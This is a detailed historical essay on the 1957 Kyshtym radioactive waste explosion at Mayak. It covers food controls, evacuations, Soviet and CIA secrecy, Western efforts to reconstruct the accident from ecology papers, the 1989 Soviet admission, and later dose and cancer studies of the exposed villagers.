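Food inspection began in the autumn of 1957, but inspectors had no limits to compare their measurements with. The first provisional limits for food and fodder date from 7 May 1958, 220 days after the explosion. Before the accident, the only laboratory in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk provinces that could measure radioactive substances in food belonged to Mayak. Neither province had its own radiological service or trained staff, so Mayak, which had contaminated the harvest, was the only organization able to test it.

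In the first two years, inspectors withdrew 130 tonnes of crops, 240 tonnes of potatoes, 100 tonnes of meat and 70 tonnes of milk, only 2 to 3 percent of the annual supply of food and fodder in the affected households. Brown describes a system in which monitors bought and destroyed produce that exceeded a contamination threshold, which gave farmers a reason to hand it over. But residents of some villages still took in more radioactivity than the limits allowed.

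The first months were especially dangerous because much of the harvested grain was lying in the open or in poorly covered stores when the cloud passed, and fallout landed directly on it. Reconstructed diets indicate that by the end of April 1958, residents had taken in about 64 percent of the cerium-144 they would ever eat and roughly 90 percent of the zirconium-95 and niobium-95. The food limits introduced in May came too late to prevent most of this exposure, which mainly affected the stomach and intestines.

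The limits were more useful for strontium-90, which reached people more slowly. By the end of April 1958, residents had taken in only about a tenth of the strontium they eventually would. Monitors measured milk, bread, potatoes and soil for decades in five villages just outside the evacuated area, where contamination was 0.7 to 2.0 Ci/km².

In 1963 the authorities merged the remaining small collective farms into large ones specializing in beef and pork. Little strontium collects in meat, and larger farms were easier to monitor. The authorities banned these farms from growing grain and vegetables and restricted their milk production and their use of natural hay and pasture. Strontium-90 fell by a factor of three to four in the farms' milk and two to seven in their meat.

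This was probably the best designed of the long-term measures, but it came six years after the explosion. By the end of 1962, residents had already eaten about 60 percent of the strontium-90 they would eat by 1980.

### The closed land

In 1958 the authorities took 59,000 hectares of land in Chelyabinsk province out of use. They tried plowing some of it to bury the contaminated topsoil 60 or 70 centimeters down, where the wind could not spread it. One published figure for the area plowed is 20 hectares, so either this was a small trial or the figure is a misprint. The method did little good, because windborne dust was a serious problem only near the plant and only in 1957 and 1958.

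According to ATOMICA, the authorities had nearly finished decontaminating the farmland by 1978 and had returned 40,000 of the 59,000 hectares to farming. Natural decay alone cannot explain so large a return. Strontium-90 lost only about 40 percent of its activity in those two decades, so land that began above about 3.3 Ci/km² would still have exceeded the threshold of 2 Ci/km², and much of the reopened land probably did. By then some strontium had sunk below the roots, and farmers had other ways to limit contamination, such as using the land to raise livestock for meat.

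The remaining land became a reserve open only to scientific work. It includes the part of the trace nearest Mayak, where contamination was 100 to 600 Ci/km². Brown describes the research station there as the world's first outdoor laboratory for studying radioactivity in nature. Its scientists looked for ways to clean soil and grow edible crops after a nuclear war, and their findings were useful after Chernobyl in 1986.

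Police guarded the closed zone, but villagers continued to graze animals and cut hay there. Akleyev and colleagues blame the shortage of clean pasture. The villagers also used the land because officials had never told them about the contamination, as Akleyev and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the same behavior along the Techa.

### What the villagers saw

Brown writes that people in 87 villages were bringing in an unusually good harvest when the cloud arrived. They heard the explosion and noticed a "gray rain", then went on working. The next day soldiers in protective suits told them to bury their crops in pits. Men, women and children did this with bare hands and often bare feet. Radiation monitors later found contamination on the fields, houses, animals and people, and measured 40 to 50 microroentgens a second at the children's bellies. At that rate, a plutonium worker would have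 reached his daily limit in about 20 minutes.

Brown's essay is a historian's summary, so it does not show how the villagers described that week. Her account matches that of the Environment & Society Portal, a site on environmental history, which says that peasants had to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and plow their fields without any official explanation. It adds that everybody could work out that there had been a serious accident at Mayak. They could not have known which food was dangerous or for how long.

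Many of these people were Tatars or Bashkirs, who made up 40 percent of the 21,427 residents in the later health study. That study covers both evacuated villages and 14 nearby villages that were not evacuated. Akleyev and colleagues do not give the ethnic mix of each, so their figures cannot show whether officials moved Russian villages more readily.

The different treatment of two villages named Karabolka makes the possibility of prejudice hard to dismiss. The government ordered the evacuation of Russkaya ("Russian") Karabolka in February 1958, and everyone had left by the end of that year. Tatarskaya ("Tatar") Karabolka is not on the list of evacuated villages. Wieser and colleagues, who measured radiation doses in teeth from residents of the closed city, included a tooth from a person who was born in Tatarskaya Karabolka in 1959 and lived there until 1977. The amount of strontium-90 that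 fell on each village would be the decisive evidence. Without it, the different treatment could reflect the path of the cloud, a shortage of houses or prejudice.

Wieser and colleagues cite an estimate that people in villages that stayed received less than 50 milligray of external radiation over a lifetime. But teeth from two other villages that are not on the list, Golubinka and Bagaryak, showed 1,150 and 2,490 milligray. Dental X-rays, beta radiation or work at contaminated sites could have raised the dose in the enamel far above the dose to the rest of the body. Two teeth are too few to overturn an estimate for whole villages, but they are a reason to check it with more teeth from people who stayed.

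Since the early 2000s, villagers whom the authorities did not move have sued the Russian government over illnesses they blame on the accident. Brown reports that they have had little success.

### Better than on the Techa?

Akleyev and colleagues argue that the authorities protected people much more effectively after the explosion than they had along the Techa River, where Mayak had released liquid waste since 1949. Doctors examined people in the nearest villages within days, compared with a year and a half on the Techa. The first evacuation began within two weeks, whereas the river villages had no emergency protection. The researchers estimate a combined dose of 340 person-sieverts for 21,014 people on the trace and 2,980 for 29,647 on the Techa. These doses average about 16 millisieverts per person on the trace and 100 on the river.

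Population records also support the claim that the later removals were quicker. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova compared the two areas in a second 2025 paper, *Оценка продолжительности реализации мероприятий по переселению* ("Assessing How Long the Resettlement Measures Took"), counting any part of a calendar year as a year. On the trace, removals began in the year of the order and took an average of 1.4 years to empty a village. On the Techa, the average was 3.6 years from the order to the last departure, including 2.1 years for the move itself. Among villages in Chelyabinsk province alone, the difference in moving time was statistically significant for larger villages but not for those with fewer than 200 people.

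A lower dose does not by itself prove that the response was better. Techa villagers had drunk contaminated water for years, while most of the radioactivity on the trace arrived in one night and decayed quickly. Most people in the trace study also lived where the fallout was light. The median marrow dose in the study was 0.01 gray and the mean was 0.12, so a small number of people received much of the total dose.

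The avoided doses are better evidence, and for the first evacuation they support Akleyev and colleagues' argument. If the 1,100 people had stayed, they would have received nearly 10,000 more person-sieverts, about thirty times the dose of the entire study group, and many would probably have developed acute radiation sickness. The argument is much weaker beyond those three villages. Food inspectors worked for seven months without limits to enforce, most of the other evacuees had already received most of their dose when they were moved, and secrecy undermined the closed zone as it had undermined the ban on using the Techa.

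The faster work on the trace may also have slowed the evacuation of the Techa. In March 1957, six months before the explosion, the government ordered 13 more river villages to move. These took an average of 4.1 years to empty, compared with 2.7 years for most of the villages ordered to move in 1954. Kurmanovo, on the stretch of river that the hygienist Marey had wanted emptied in 1953, did not move until 1960. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova do not link the slower evacuation to the work on the trace, but the same ministry was responsible for both. It was already short of housing and also had to find homes for more than 10,000 people from the trace.

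## How the accident was hidden and how it came out

People across the southern Urals heard the explosion or watched soldiers order farmers to bury a harvest, so the authorities could not hide that something had happened at Mayak. They did hide what had exploded, what had fallen on the land and how far the contamination reached. Official silence inside the Soviet Union lasted nearly 32 years. Rumors reached Western newspapers within seven months, but they were vague and contradictory, and almost two decades passed before a scientist found a way to check them.

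### Silence in the Urals

The rules that hid the plant also hid the accident. Chelyabinsk-40 was missing from the maps, and its residents had sworn not to discuss their work. Some villagers under the cloud had probably made a similar promise, which the authorities had required of people they moved from the Techa River.

Thomas Rabl's article for the Environment & Society Portal describes bluish-violet colors in the sky on the afternoon of the explosion. The regional press speculated that they were polar lights appearing unusually far south. Polar lights do reach lower latitudes when the sun is near a peak of activity, as it was in 1957, but they are too faint to see in daylight, and the tank exploded at 4:20 pm. Rabl does not show whether an official planted the story or a journalist made an honest guess.

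People who drove through the closed land could see part of what was being hidden. In 1960 or 1961 the Soviet scientist Lev Tumerman traveled by road between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk. A sign warned drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers and to go through at top speed. He saw the chimneys of destroyed houses, but no fields, herds or people. Local people told him that a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym had exploded, though nobody knew how. Tumerman emigrated to Israel in 1972. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) quotes his letters.

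Soran and Stillman, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, also collected descriptions of an army training range near Chelyabinsk. Reconnaissance troops drove through contaminated ground there for about 20 minutes, measuring the radiation. Someone had told the troops that a reactor exploded in 1956, but both the cause and the year were wrong.

Scientists who studied the contaminated land could not say in their papers how it had been contaminated. In 1958 an old professor invited the biologist Zhores Medvedev to work at one of the new research stations. As Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of Medvedev's later book, the job came with full censorship, including a ban on publishing, and Medvedev turned it down. The names of former associates who took part disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s. When censorship eased, these scientists wrote about land that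 had received a "single treatment" or an "experimental" dose of radioactivity, without saying where it was.

In 1971 Soviet scientists presented some of this work at an international conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Nobody asked them any questions about it. Sir John Hill, who headed the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, chaired the session.

### Rumors abroad and the CIA's files

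On 13 April 1958 Denmark's largest newspaper, *Berlingske Tidende*, citing diplomatic sources, reported that a "catastrophic accident" had forced the Soviet Union to break off its nuclear tests. The *New York Times* carried the story the next day. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents included an unconfirmed report about a reactor. Soran and Stillman list all three reports, none of which mentions waste.

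The CIA's first known report of the accident is dated 23 May 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently said that an accidental atomic explosion that spring was common knowledge in the Soviet Union. In the most widely accepted version, scores of people had died. The public learned of the report more than 19 years later, through stories such as the New Zealand Press Association's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (November 1977).

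Critical Mass, an American citizens' energy group, had asked the CIA for its files that September under the Freedom of Information Act. In November the agency released 14 documents and withheld 15 others, mainly on grounds of national security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a 2021 release of a staff paper from June 1978, lists what the group received. Three items were press material. Six were intelligence reports from May 1958 to December 1961, four dated from September 1976 to March 1977, and one had no clear date. The CIA may have lost interest for the almost 15 years between the two sets of documents, or the withheld documents may date from those years.

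The sources behind these reports agreed on the region but not on the date. The fairgoers in Brussels gave the date as spring 1958. A refugee in Germany told of an explosion in Chelyabinsk province in spring 1959, and a former resident of the province heard in a hospital there about one in April 1960. She also remembered radio and newspaper claims that the United States was sending poison through the air and that it fell with the rain. If she remembered correctly, this cover story was bolder than the one about polar lights, but nobody else in these files confirms it.

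Some of the material was more reliable than it looked. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified records, quotes an account that every shop selling milk, meat and other food closed as a precaution in "Tomensk-Uralskiy", almost certainly a misspelling of Kamensk-Uralsky, a Urals city that lay in the direction the cloud took. The same documents describe a Soviet film in which a 20-megaton bomb destroyed a specially built city and only its subway survived. An analyst in 1961 could not easily have told which of these stories to believe.

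### Medvedev's article

Medvedev, a biochemist and geneticist, had spent time in a psychiatric hospital because of his book attacking Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who rejected genetics with Stalin's support. He lived in London from 1973. In *Two decades of dissidence*, an article for the British magazine *New Scientist*, Medvedev (1976) explained how Soviet scientists had come to oppose their government. One reason, he wrote in passing, was a "tragic catastrophe" in the Urals that had made nuclear physicists take the genetic effects of radiation seriously.

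Zhores Medvedev was right that stored nuclear waste had overheated and exploded, and that strong winds had carried the radioactivity a long way. He also knew that villages had been evacuated too late and that biologists had set up stations around the contaminated land. But he dated the explosion to 1958, placed it near a town he called Blagoveshensk, said the waste had been buried at a shallow depth and blamed nuclear reactions. He wrote that hundreds had died, but admitted that nobody had published the real figures.

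When a reporter asked Hill about the story a few days later, he called it "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination", and newspapers in several countries repeated his words. Patterson writes that Medvedev was dumbfounded, because he had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident.

In February 1977 W. K. Benson, an intelligence official at the US energy research agency, told a colleague that the agency knew of no atomic site near Blagoveshensk and that its older reports of an accident in the Urals were "very vague". He guessed, correctly, that Medvedev might have the location wrong. He added that no American had visited a Soviet fuel reprocessing plant.

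After the CIA released its files, Congressman Morris Udall asked the Department of Energy what they meant for American waste storage. Under Secretary Dale Myers replied in January 1978 that the department's safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. He assumed that the Soviet Union, like the United States, kept its high-level waste in modern steel tanks. Tank 14 was steel, but it also contained sodium acetate, from a process that no Western plant used, and its cooling had failed. An analyst who knew only American tanks had no reason to think of either problem.

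That spring an American delegation visiting the Soviet Union on nuclear safety business showed its hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident. L. M. Voronin, the official in charge of the visit, answered that his side knew nothing of such incidents and dealt only with peaceful power plants. That may have been true of some of the Soviets present, since Minsredmash kept its work secret from other agencies as well as from foreigners.

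### Finding an accident in papers about deer

Medvedev answered his critics by searching the Soviet scientific literature for ecology papers by his former associates. He compared the papers he found with ordinary research of the same kind and noted where they were oddly incomplete. He published his findings in 1979 in the book *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*.

Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had reviewed much of the same literature with two colleagues and found at least 115 papers, published in many journals over about ten years. He explained their reasoning to American regulators on 24 May 1979, and the transcript is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979).

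Their argument began with the amount of radioactivity. Some of the land held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square meter, or 3,400 Ci/km², which is 1,700 times the level at which Soviet officials evacuated villages. A scientist tracing strontium through a food chain needs far less, and Auerbach thought this amount was nearly enough to poison the plants and animals under study. It was therefore unlikely that anyone had spread it on purpose.

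The animals showed that the contaminated area was large. The scientists had collected 21 contaminated deer, which range widely and were presumably only part of a bigger population. If, for illustration, the forest had one deer per square kilometer and the scientists shot a fifth of them, the herd would have needed about 100 square kilometers. The papers also described three contaminated lakes of between 4.5 and about 20 square kilometers, far too big for an experiment. Medvedev found a study in which radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, with the worst damage on the windward side of the forest, as would be expected if a radioactive cloud had arrived on the wind.

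In one early study of a lake, the main radioactive substance was cerium-144. It decays so quickly that the waste must have been only a year or two old when it reached the water. This was evidence against Medvedev's account of waste buried over many years, but it fits the mixture in tank 14.

The Soviet papers named the species but not the place. The Oak Ridge team compared the trees, soils and lakes with Soviet maps of plant and animal life, and only one region had that combination. A single paper also mentioned Chelyabinsk province, presumably because a censor had missed the reference.

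Medvedev's estimate for one lake shows how the method could go wrong. The Soviet scientist Ilenko had reported about 0.2 microcuries of strontium-90 per liter of its water. Medvedev assumed that the lake had no outlet and had collected the strontium from all the land around it, and concluded that it had received a billion curies. Auerbach objected that the lake did have an outlet, and that strontium in soil does not all wash into a lake within ten years. A billion curies was also more than the American waste tanks at Hanford, in Washington state, held after decades of military production. Auerbach's team estimated between 100,000 and a million curies.

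Later data on tank 14 show that Auerbach was much closer than Medvedev. The tank held about 544,000 curies of strontium-90, so Medvedev's figure was about 1,800 times too high. But the cloud carried only about 54,000 curies off the site, a little over half the low end of Auerbach's estimate. Unless his team also overestimated, the lake must have received most of its strontium in some other way. Auerbach had suggested that the plant might have been discharging waste into it for years, as Mayak did with several of its reservoirs. Because the Soviet authors disguised every site in the same way, Medvedev could not separate the effects of the explosion from those of routine dumping.

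### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

In May 1979 Auerbach thought an accident at a waste store was the best explanation, but he could not exclude chronic discharges into water. His list of possible causes included a nuclear chain reaction in the waste, a hydrogen explosion and a chemical explosion of nitrates mixed with leftover solvents. For the last, he cited the 1947 ammonium nitrate explosion at Texas City. His laboratory, which worked for the Department of Energy, was treating such an accident as plausible, although the department's under secretary had told Congress that his analysts could not conceive of one.

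In December 1979, *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, by Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, set out the evidence in full. The following July they published their conclusions in the journal *Science*, and The Christian Science Monitor summarized them in *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. They now considered a chemical explosion of high-level waste from a military plutonium plant the most likely cause, and placed it within 50 kilometers of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958.

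Scientists at Los Alamos disagreed with Medvedev. Harold Agnew, the laboratory's director, and the physicist Edward Teller had already challenged him to produce "concrete evidence", which was hard for an exile stripped of his citizenship to do. In 1979 W. Stratton and colleagues criticized him in *Science*. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, an essay on the Understanding Society blog, quotes their main points. They argued that engineers can calculate the heat from fission products precisely, so a tank's designers would have provided reliable cooling. They suggested instead that rain had brought down fallout from one or more large bomb tests, perhaps at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles to the north.

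The heat can be calculated, but this does not mean that the cooling works. *Soviet nuclear disasters* makes the same criticism, that Stratton and colleagues trusted Soviet management because they trusted Soviet science. The bomb theory also had a problem that did not depend on knowing anything about Mayak. Bomb fallout contains similar amounts of strontium-90 and cesium-137, and nobody removes the cesium from it, but the Soviet field studies reported over 100 times as much strontium as cesium. Auerbach pointed out that someone must have removed the cesium before the release, possibly to make radiation sources for sterilizing food.

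Stratton and colleagues also found it hard to believe that only one person would have discussed such a large event in over 20 years, although Tumerman's letter about it had appeared in the *Jerusalem Post* in December 1976.

Soran and Stillman, who wrote their report at the Department of Energy's request, accepted that the land east of Kyshtym was contaminated but denied that a waste accident had caused it. Since no Westerner had seen the plant, they used Hanford as their model. Hanford's reactors discharged their cooling water into the Columbia River, so they inferred that Mayak's had probably discharged theirs into the Techa, which has about a thousandth of the Columbia's flow. They thought the chemical plant's smokestack had caused acid rain that killed the vegetation. They explained the ruined houses Tumerman saw as the remains of villages that officials had evacuated because of the river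 and burned so that nobody would return.

Soran and Stillman also proposed that the plant had poured liquid waste into a dry lake bed, where it dried out and spring winds blew the contaminated clay over the countryside. Mayak had in fact sent waste to a bog, Karachay, and wind did spread dust from it. They also considered whether the dried waste could have exploded, if it contained ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent. The 1957 explosion was that kind of reaction, but it happened in a storage tank. Soran and Stillman concluded that a series of minor incidents, made worse by "sloppy practices", was more probable than a disaster.

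The last row of the table gives Soviet figures for comparison. They come from a paper by the physician L. A. Buldakov and others, which the Soviet delegation took to a symposium in Vienna in November 1989.

| Account | Cause | Date | Contaminated area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev, 1976–79 | Nuclear reactions in buried waste | 1958, later 1957–58 | Probably over 2,600 km² |
| Stratton and colleagues, 1979 | Fallout from bomb tests | Not fixed | Possibly much exaggerated |
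| Oak Ridge, 1979–80 | Chemical explosion of high-level waste | Winter 1957–58 | 25–100 km² at high levels, perhaps over 1,000 km² in all |
| Soran and Stillman, 1982 | River discharges, smoke, and dust from a dried waste pond | From the late 1940s | No total given |
| Soviet data, 1989 | Chemical explosion of nitrate and acetate waste | 29 September 1957 | 20 km² above 1,000 Ci/km², 1,000 km² above 2 Ci/km², 15,000 km² above 0.1 Ci/km² |

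Oak Ridge produced the best analysis. In his briefing, Auerbach defined high contamination as about 1,000 Ci/km² or more of strontium-90 and put the affected area above 25 square kilometers, close to the Soviet figure of 20. The team's later range went up to 100 square kilometers, which was too high if they kept the same definition, because contaminating that much land would have taken more strontium than left the site. Medvedev's total of over 1,000 square miles was reasonable, since it falls between the Soviet figures for light and moderate contamination. Soran and Stillman described the Techa River well but missed the explosion.

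Part of Oak Ridge's advantage was that its ecologists understood the papers. The Los Alamos scientists knew more about waste tanks and bombs, but they judged what could have happened at a Soviet installation by what they knew of American ones. Soran and Stillman also complained that Oak Ridge had followed Medvedev's approach. The complaint was reasonable, because Oak Ridge's study and Medvedev's relied on much of the same evidence and so could not fully confirm each other.

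### Did the CIA protect the nuclear industry?

Rabl writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the accident from informants and aerial photographs, but kept it quiet to avoid damaging the young nuclear industry or raising questions about Hanford. Critical Mass had already accused the agency in 1977 of hiding the news for nearly 20 years.

The documents show that the CIA held several reports by the end of 1961 and kept them secret until a citizens' group asked for them. They also show that American nuclear officials had access to some of this intelligence. The energy research agency found CIA documents in its own files while handling a similar request, and Myers told Udall that his department had known of the accident for some time.

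The released CIA reports are mostly hearsay with the wrong dates, and they do not settle whether a reactor, a bomb or a waste store had exploded. The 15 withheld documents may include the aerial photographs and better evidence. No released document from around 1960 gives a reason for the CIA's silence. It can be explained without a motive connected with the nuclear industry, because the CIA routinely kept its intelligence about Soviet plutonium secret.

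The best evidence for the accusation is *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a CIA memo to the director dated 20 October 1978. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo recommended against it, citing the "intense debate" in the United States over nuclear power and waste storage and warning that the agency could "get caught in the middle". It added that there was no pressure at the time to release anything.

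This proves that domestic nuclear politics influenced the CIA's silence in 1978. But the memo's author was worried about the CIA rather than the industry, and he considered the explosion of a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". He therefore expected a published account to contradict Medvedev, which would have helped the industry. If the CIA had shared his view and wanted to protect nuclear power, it would have had a good reason to publish. The memo does not mention Hanford.

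The Department of Energy had a more direct interest, since it managed Hanford's tanks and had to defend them before Congress. Soran and Stillman wrote that Medvedev's claims "bear heavily" on American waste disposal, and their report, commissioned by the department, concluded that there had been no waste accident. The department's interest is a reason to read the report skeptically, but it does not show that anyone told them what to find. Researchers at Oak Ridge, which depended on the same department, reached the opposite conclusion and published it in a leading journal.

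American regulators had to work without the intelligence on the accident. When Auerbach began his briefing, Commissioner John Ahearne repeatedly asked him whether he had seen classified material and whether it would help the commission. Auerbach called it a very difficult question. He said that no classified material had changed what he was about to present, and that he could not judge what the commission needed.

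### The admission of 1989

The Soviet government acknowledged the accident on 16 June 1989, while people in Chelyabinsk were debating whether to build a new nuclear power plant in the region. Nikipelov, the first deputy minister, described the explosion at a news conference that the local press reported. Tass then mentioned it in a short item about the debate. According to a quote in the Deseret News, the government had stayed silent because the accident happened at a defense plant.

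Nikipelov also used the accident as an argument for the new power station. He said that some reservoirs had remained contaminated since 1957 and that the station would purify them by evaporating their water. This account was at best incomplete, because Mayak had been putting waste into the Techa and its reservoirs since 1949, and the explosion sent most of its radioactivity elsewhere. Readers of the Tass report would have blamed the accident for contamination that came mostly from the plant's deliberate discharges.

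Tass reported that the explosion had killed nobody, that radiation had returned to safe levels by 1974 and that economic activity had resumed by 1978 in more than 80 percent of the contaminated zone. The Los Angeles Times noted that Tass did not identify the radioactive substances or say whether the plant was still operating. The plant was still making plutonium.

Foreign governments wanted more information, and in July Soviet specialists sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a report that attributed the accident to a cooling failure and a chemical explosion. The agency circulated it as INFCIRC/368, *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals on 29 September 1957*. According to ATOMICA's summary, 68 percent of the affected farmland was back in use. Tass had announced 80 percent a month earlier, although the two figures may not cover the same land.

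At the Vienna symposium in November, foreign specialists could for the first time hear a detailed scientific account and question its authors. *Medical Consequences of the Radiation Accident in the Southern Urals in 1957* (Buldakov, Demin and colleagues, 1990) listed the radioactive substances, the areas within each contour, and the doses and dates of the evacuations. Its nine authors reported finding no effect on the health of the population. Eight of them belonged to the Ministry of Health's Institute of Biophysics, which had a branch at Mayak, and the ninth to the state committee on atomic energy.

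Their numbers were not entirely consistent. They gave the first group of evacuees as 1,150 people in one place and 600 in another, and the total as 10,180 in the text and 10,830 in a table. Later studies give a total of 11,680. But the figures were detailed enough to compare with the American estimates. They put the peak contamination at 4,000 Ci/km², not far above the 3,400 that Auerbach had found in the disguised papers. They also reported very little cesium, about a tenth of the share that Mayak's own specialists gave in 2013. The ratio of strontium to cesium in the old ecology papers fits the smaller share better.

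Buldakov and colleagues left out the plant itself. They gave the release as 2 million curies, counting only what the wind carried away and not the 18 million that fell around the tank. The highest average dose they gave was 52 rem, for the villagers evacuated first. Later estimates put the average dose of soldiers in the construction units near the tank at about twice that. The paper's tables of exposed people omit the soldiers, the prisoners and the tens of thousands of people who cleaned the site.

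## Radiation doses, illness and who held the data

The 1989 paper by Buldakov and colleagues found no harm to the population. Lyudmila Krestinina, an epidemiologist who co-wrote it, later headed the laboratory whose cancer studies modified that finding. These studies suggest that radiation caused about 26 cancer deaths among 21,427 villagers over 50 years, though some of those deaths were probably due to the polluted Techa River rather than the explosion. The studies leave out the soldiers and prisoners who were near the tank.

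### Estimating doses decades later

No villager wore a radiation badge in 1957, so researchers at the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk estimated their doses decades later. The center succeeded the Institute of Biophysics branch that had studied the villagers in secret. The researchers began with the strontium-90 fallout at each settlement, which ranged from 0.1 to 650 Ci/km² across 83 settlements. They also compiled each person's address history, because a family that left after ten days received a very different dose from one that stayed until 1959.

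Strontium-90 gives off almost no gamma radiation, but the fallout contained its main ingredients in roughly constant proportions. The strontium on the ground therefore indicates how much cerium, zirconium and niobium fell with it. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, set out the calculation for radiation from outside the body:

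organ dose = strontium-90 on the ground × dose in air per unit of strontium × air-to-organ factor × (share of time outdoors + share of time indoors × indoor-to-outdoor ratio)

Buldakov and colleagues put the initial dose rate at about 150 microroentgens an hour on land contaminated at 1 Ci/km², roughly ten times the natural background. A year later the rate had fallen to about 6 percent of its initial level. The Chelyabinsk researchers therefore counted external doses for only two calendar years.

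The dose from food was harder to estimate because it depended on what people ate. Pathologists took bone samples from residents who died between 1960 and 1989, and starting in 1974, technicians measured 369 living people with a whole-body counter, which detects radiation from the body. Strontium stays in bone for years, so the amount left in a skeleton shows roughly how much the person had swallowed. In the monitored villages, the average amount fell from about 1,000 becquerels in 1960 to 500 in 1975.

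The researchers calculated total strontium intake from these human measurements and used thousands of tests of milk, bread and potatoes only to work out when people had eaten it. For each Ci/km² on the ground, a resident took in about 32,800 becquerels between 1957 and 1980. Where nobody had sampled food or bone, the researchers multiplied this figure by the local deposition. They then calculated the dose to each organ using a model of how the body absorbs, stores and loses strontium at different ages.

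By this method, the 21,427 people received an average of 28 milligray to the stomach, about as much as three CT scans. The researchers used the stomach to represent most soft tissues because the lungs and uterus received almost the same dose. Bone marrow, which lies next to the strontium in bone, received an average of 78 milligray. The highest doses were 600 milligray to the stomach and 1,900 milligray to the marrow.

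### The Techa's share of the dose

These totals include radiation from the Techa River, which had also exposed 1,431 members of the cohort, many of them before they moved into the path of the cloud. Shishkina and colleagues describe one person born in Metlino who received 0.59 gray to the stomach from radiation along the river before leaving in 1956. The 1957 fallout added 0.002 gray.

The authorities also moved some people from the fallout area to the contaminated river. Another person in the same study, born in 1943, lived in Russkaya Karabolka when the tank exploded and received 0.04 gray from the fallout. In 1958 the authorities evacuated the family to Russkaya Techa, a village on the river, 137 kilometers from Mayak's outfall. The river added only about 0.002 gray to this person's dose by 1970.

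Shishkina and colleagues also calculated the 1957 fallout dose separately for 23,710 people. It averaged about 10 milligray to the stomach and 26 to the marrow, roughly a third of the averages for the 21,427. The groups differ because the larger one includes 3,807 members of the Techa study who received some fallout, but leaving them out would raise its averages by less than a fifth even if their doses had been zero.

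The river probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. If it accounts for all of the difference, the 1,431 people received an average of about 0.7 gray to the marrow from the Techa. That is plausible for people from the villages nearest the plant, since the average for the whole Techa cohort is 0.43 gray. The highest stomach doses also suggest a contribution from the river, because the 1957 fallout gave nobody more than about 0.17 gray, even if the person with the highest external dose also had the highest dose from food.

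All these estimates are rough. Shishkina and colleagues calculated each person's dose 1,500 times, varying more than 1,800 inputs within their likely ranges. For the marrow dose from food contaminated in 1957, the typical uncertainty was a factor of 3.5. If the best estimate for someone is 10 milligray, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true dose lies between 3 and 35 milligray.

Some errors in the dose estimates affect whole villages. If surveyors overestimated the strontium on one village's soil, the estimates are too high for everyone who lived there, and studying more of its residents does not reduce the error.

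### Cancer among the villagers

The cohort includes people from 19 evacuated settlements and 14 nearby villages that were not evacuated, all in Chelyabinsk province. Krestinina and her colleagues followed them from 1957 to the end of 2006, using death certificates from Chelyabinsk and Kurgan provinces. By then 8,016 had died, 1,039 of them from solid cancers (tumors, not blood cancers).

The researchers compared people with higher doses to those with the lowest doses in the same cohort, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, evacuation and calendar period. An earlier study, covering deaths up to 1987, had compared 14,589 exposed villagers with 19,375 people from uncontaminated land in the same districts. The exposed villagers died of solid cancer more often, but their risk did not clearly rise with dose. Some other difference between the two groups, such as how carefully doctors recorded the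 cause of death, could therefore have produced the higher death rate.

In the later study, each 100 milligray raised the rate of death from solid cancer by an estimated 5.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 12.5 percent). By this estimate, radiation caused about 26 of the 1,039 solid cancer deaths, or 2.5 percent. Akleyev and colleagues compared the results with those from the Techa.

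| Group and outcome | Number | Excess relative risk per 100 mGy (95% interval) | Attributed to radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 cohort, solid cancer deaths, 1957–2006 | 1,039 | 0.057 (0.001 to 0.125) | about 26 |
| 1957 cohort, new solid cancers, 1957–2009 | 1,426 | 0.05 (−0.005 to 0.11) | about 27 |
| 1957 cohort, leukemia, 1957–2009 | 29 | 0.12 (below 0 to 0.45) | no estimate |
| Techa cohort, solid cancer deaths, 1950–2007 | 2,303 | 0.06 (0.004 to 0.13) | about 50 |
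| Techa cohort, leukemia, 1953–2007 | 72 | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.54) | about 34 |

(The leukemia rows leave out chronic lymphocytic leukemia, which most studies have not linked to radiation.)

The interval for deaths in the 1957 cohort barely excludes zero. Krestinina and her colleagues warned that the highest dose group alone produced the upward slope, and that the uncertainty at low doses was still very large. A curve in which risk rises with the square of the dose fitted the data equally well, and at 100 milligray it gives an excess risk of 0.013, less than a quarter of the other estimate. The researchers reported a significant increase in new cancer cases using a 90 percent interval, but the usual 95 percent interval includes zero.

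Akleyev and colleagues then excluded people who had previously lived on the Techa, and the excess risk of death from solid cancer in the rest of the cohort was no longer statistically significant. This fits the separate dose estimates, because the excluded people probably had most of the highest doses, on which the slope depended. Without them, the study provides very little evidence about the effects of the 1957 fallout alone.

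The fallout may still have killed some villagers, and the strongest reason to think so comes from other studies. The cohort's estimate is close to the 0.047 per 100 milligray found among survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a far more precise estimate. If about a third of the cohort's stomach dose came from the explosion, the explosion caused about ten of the 26 deaths.

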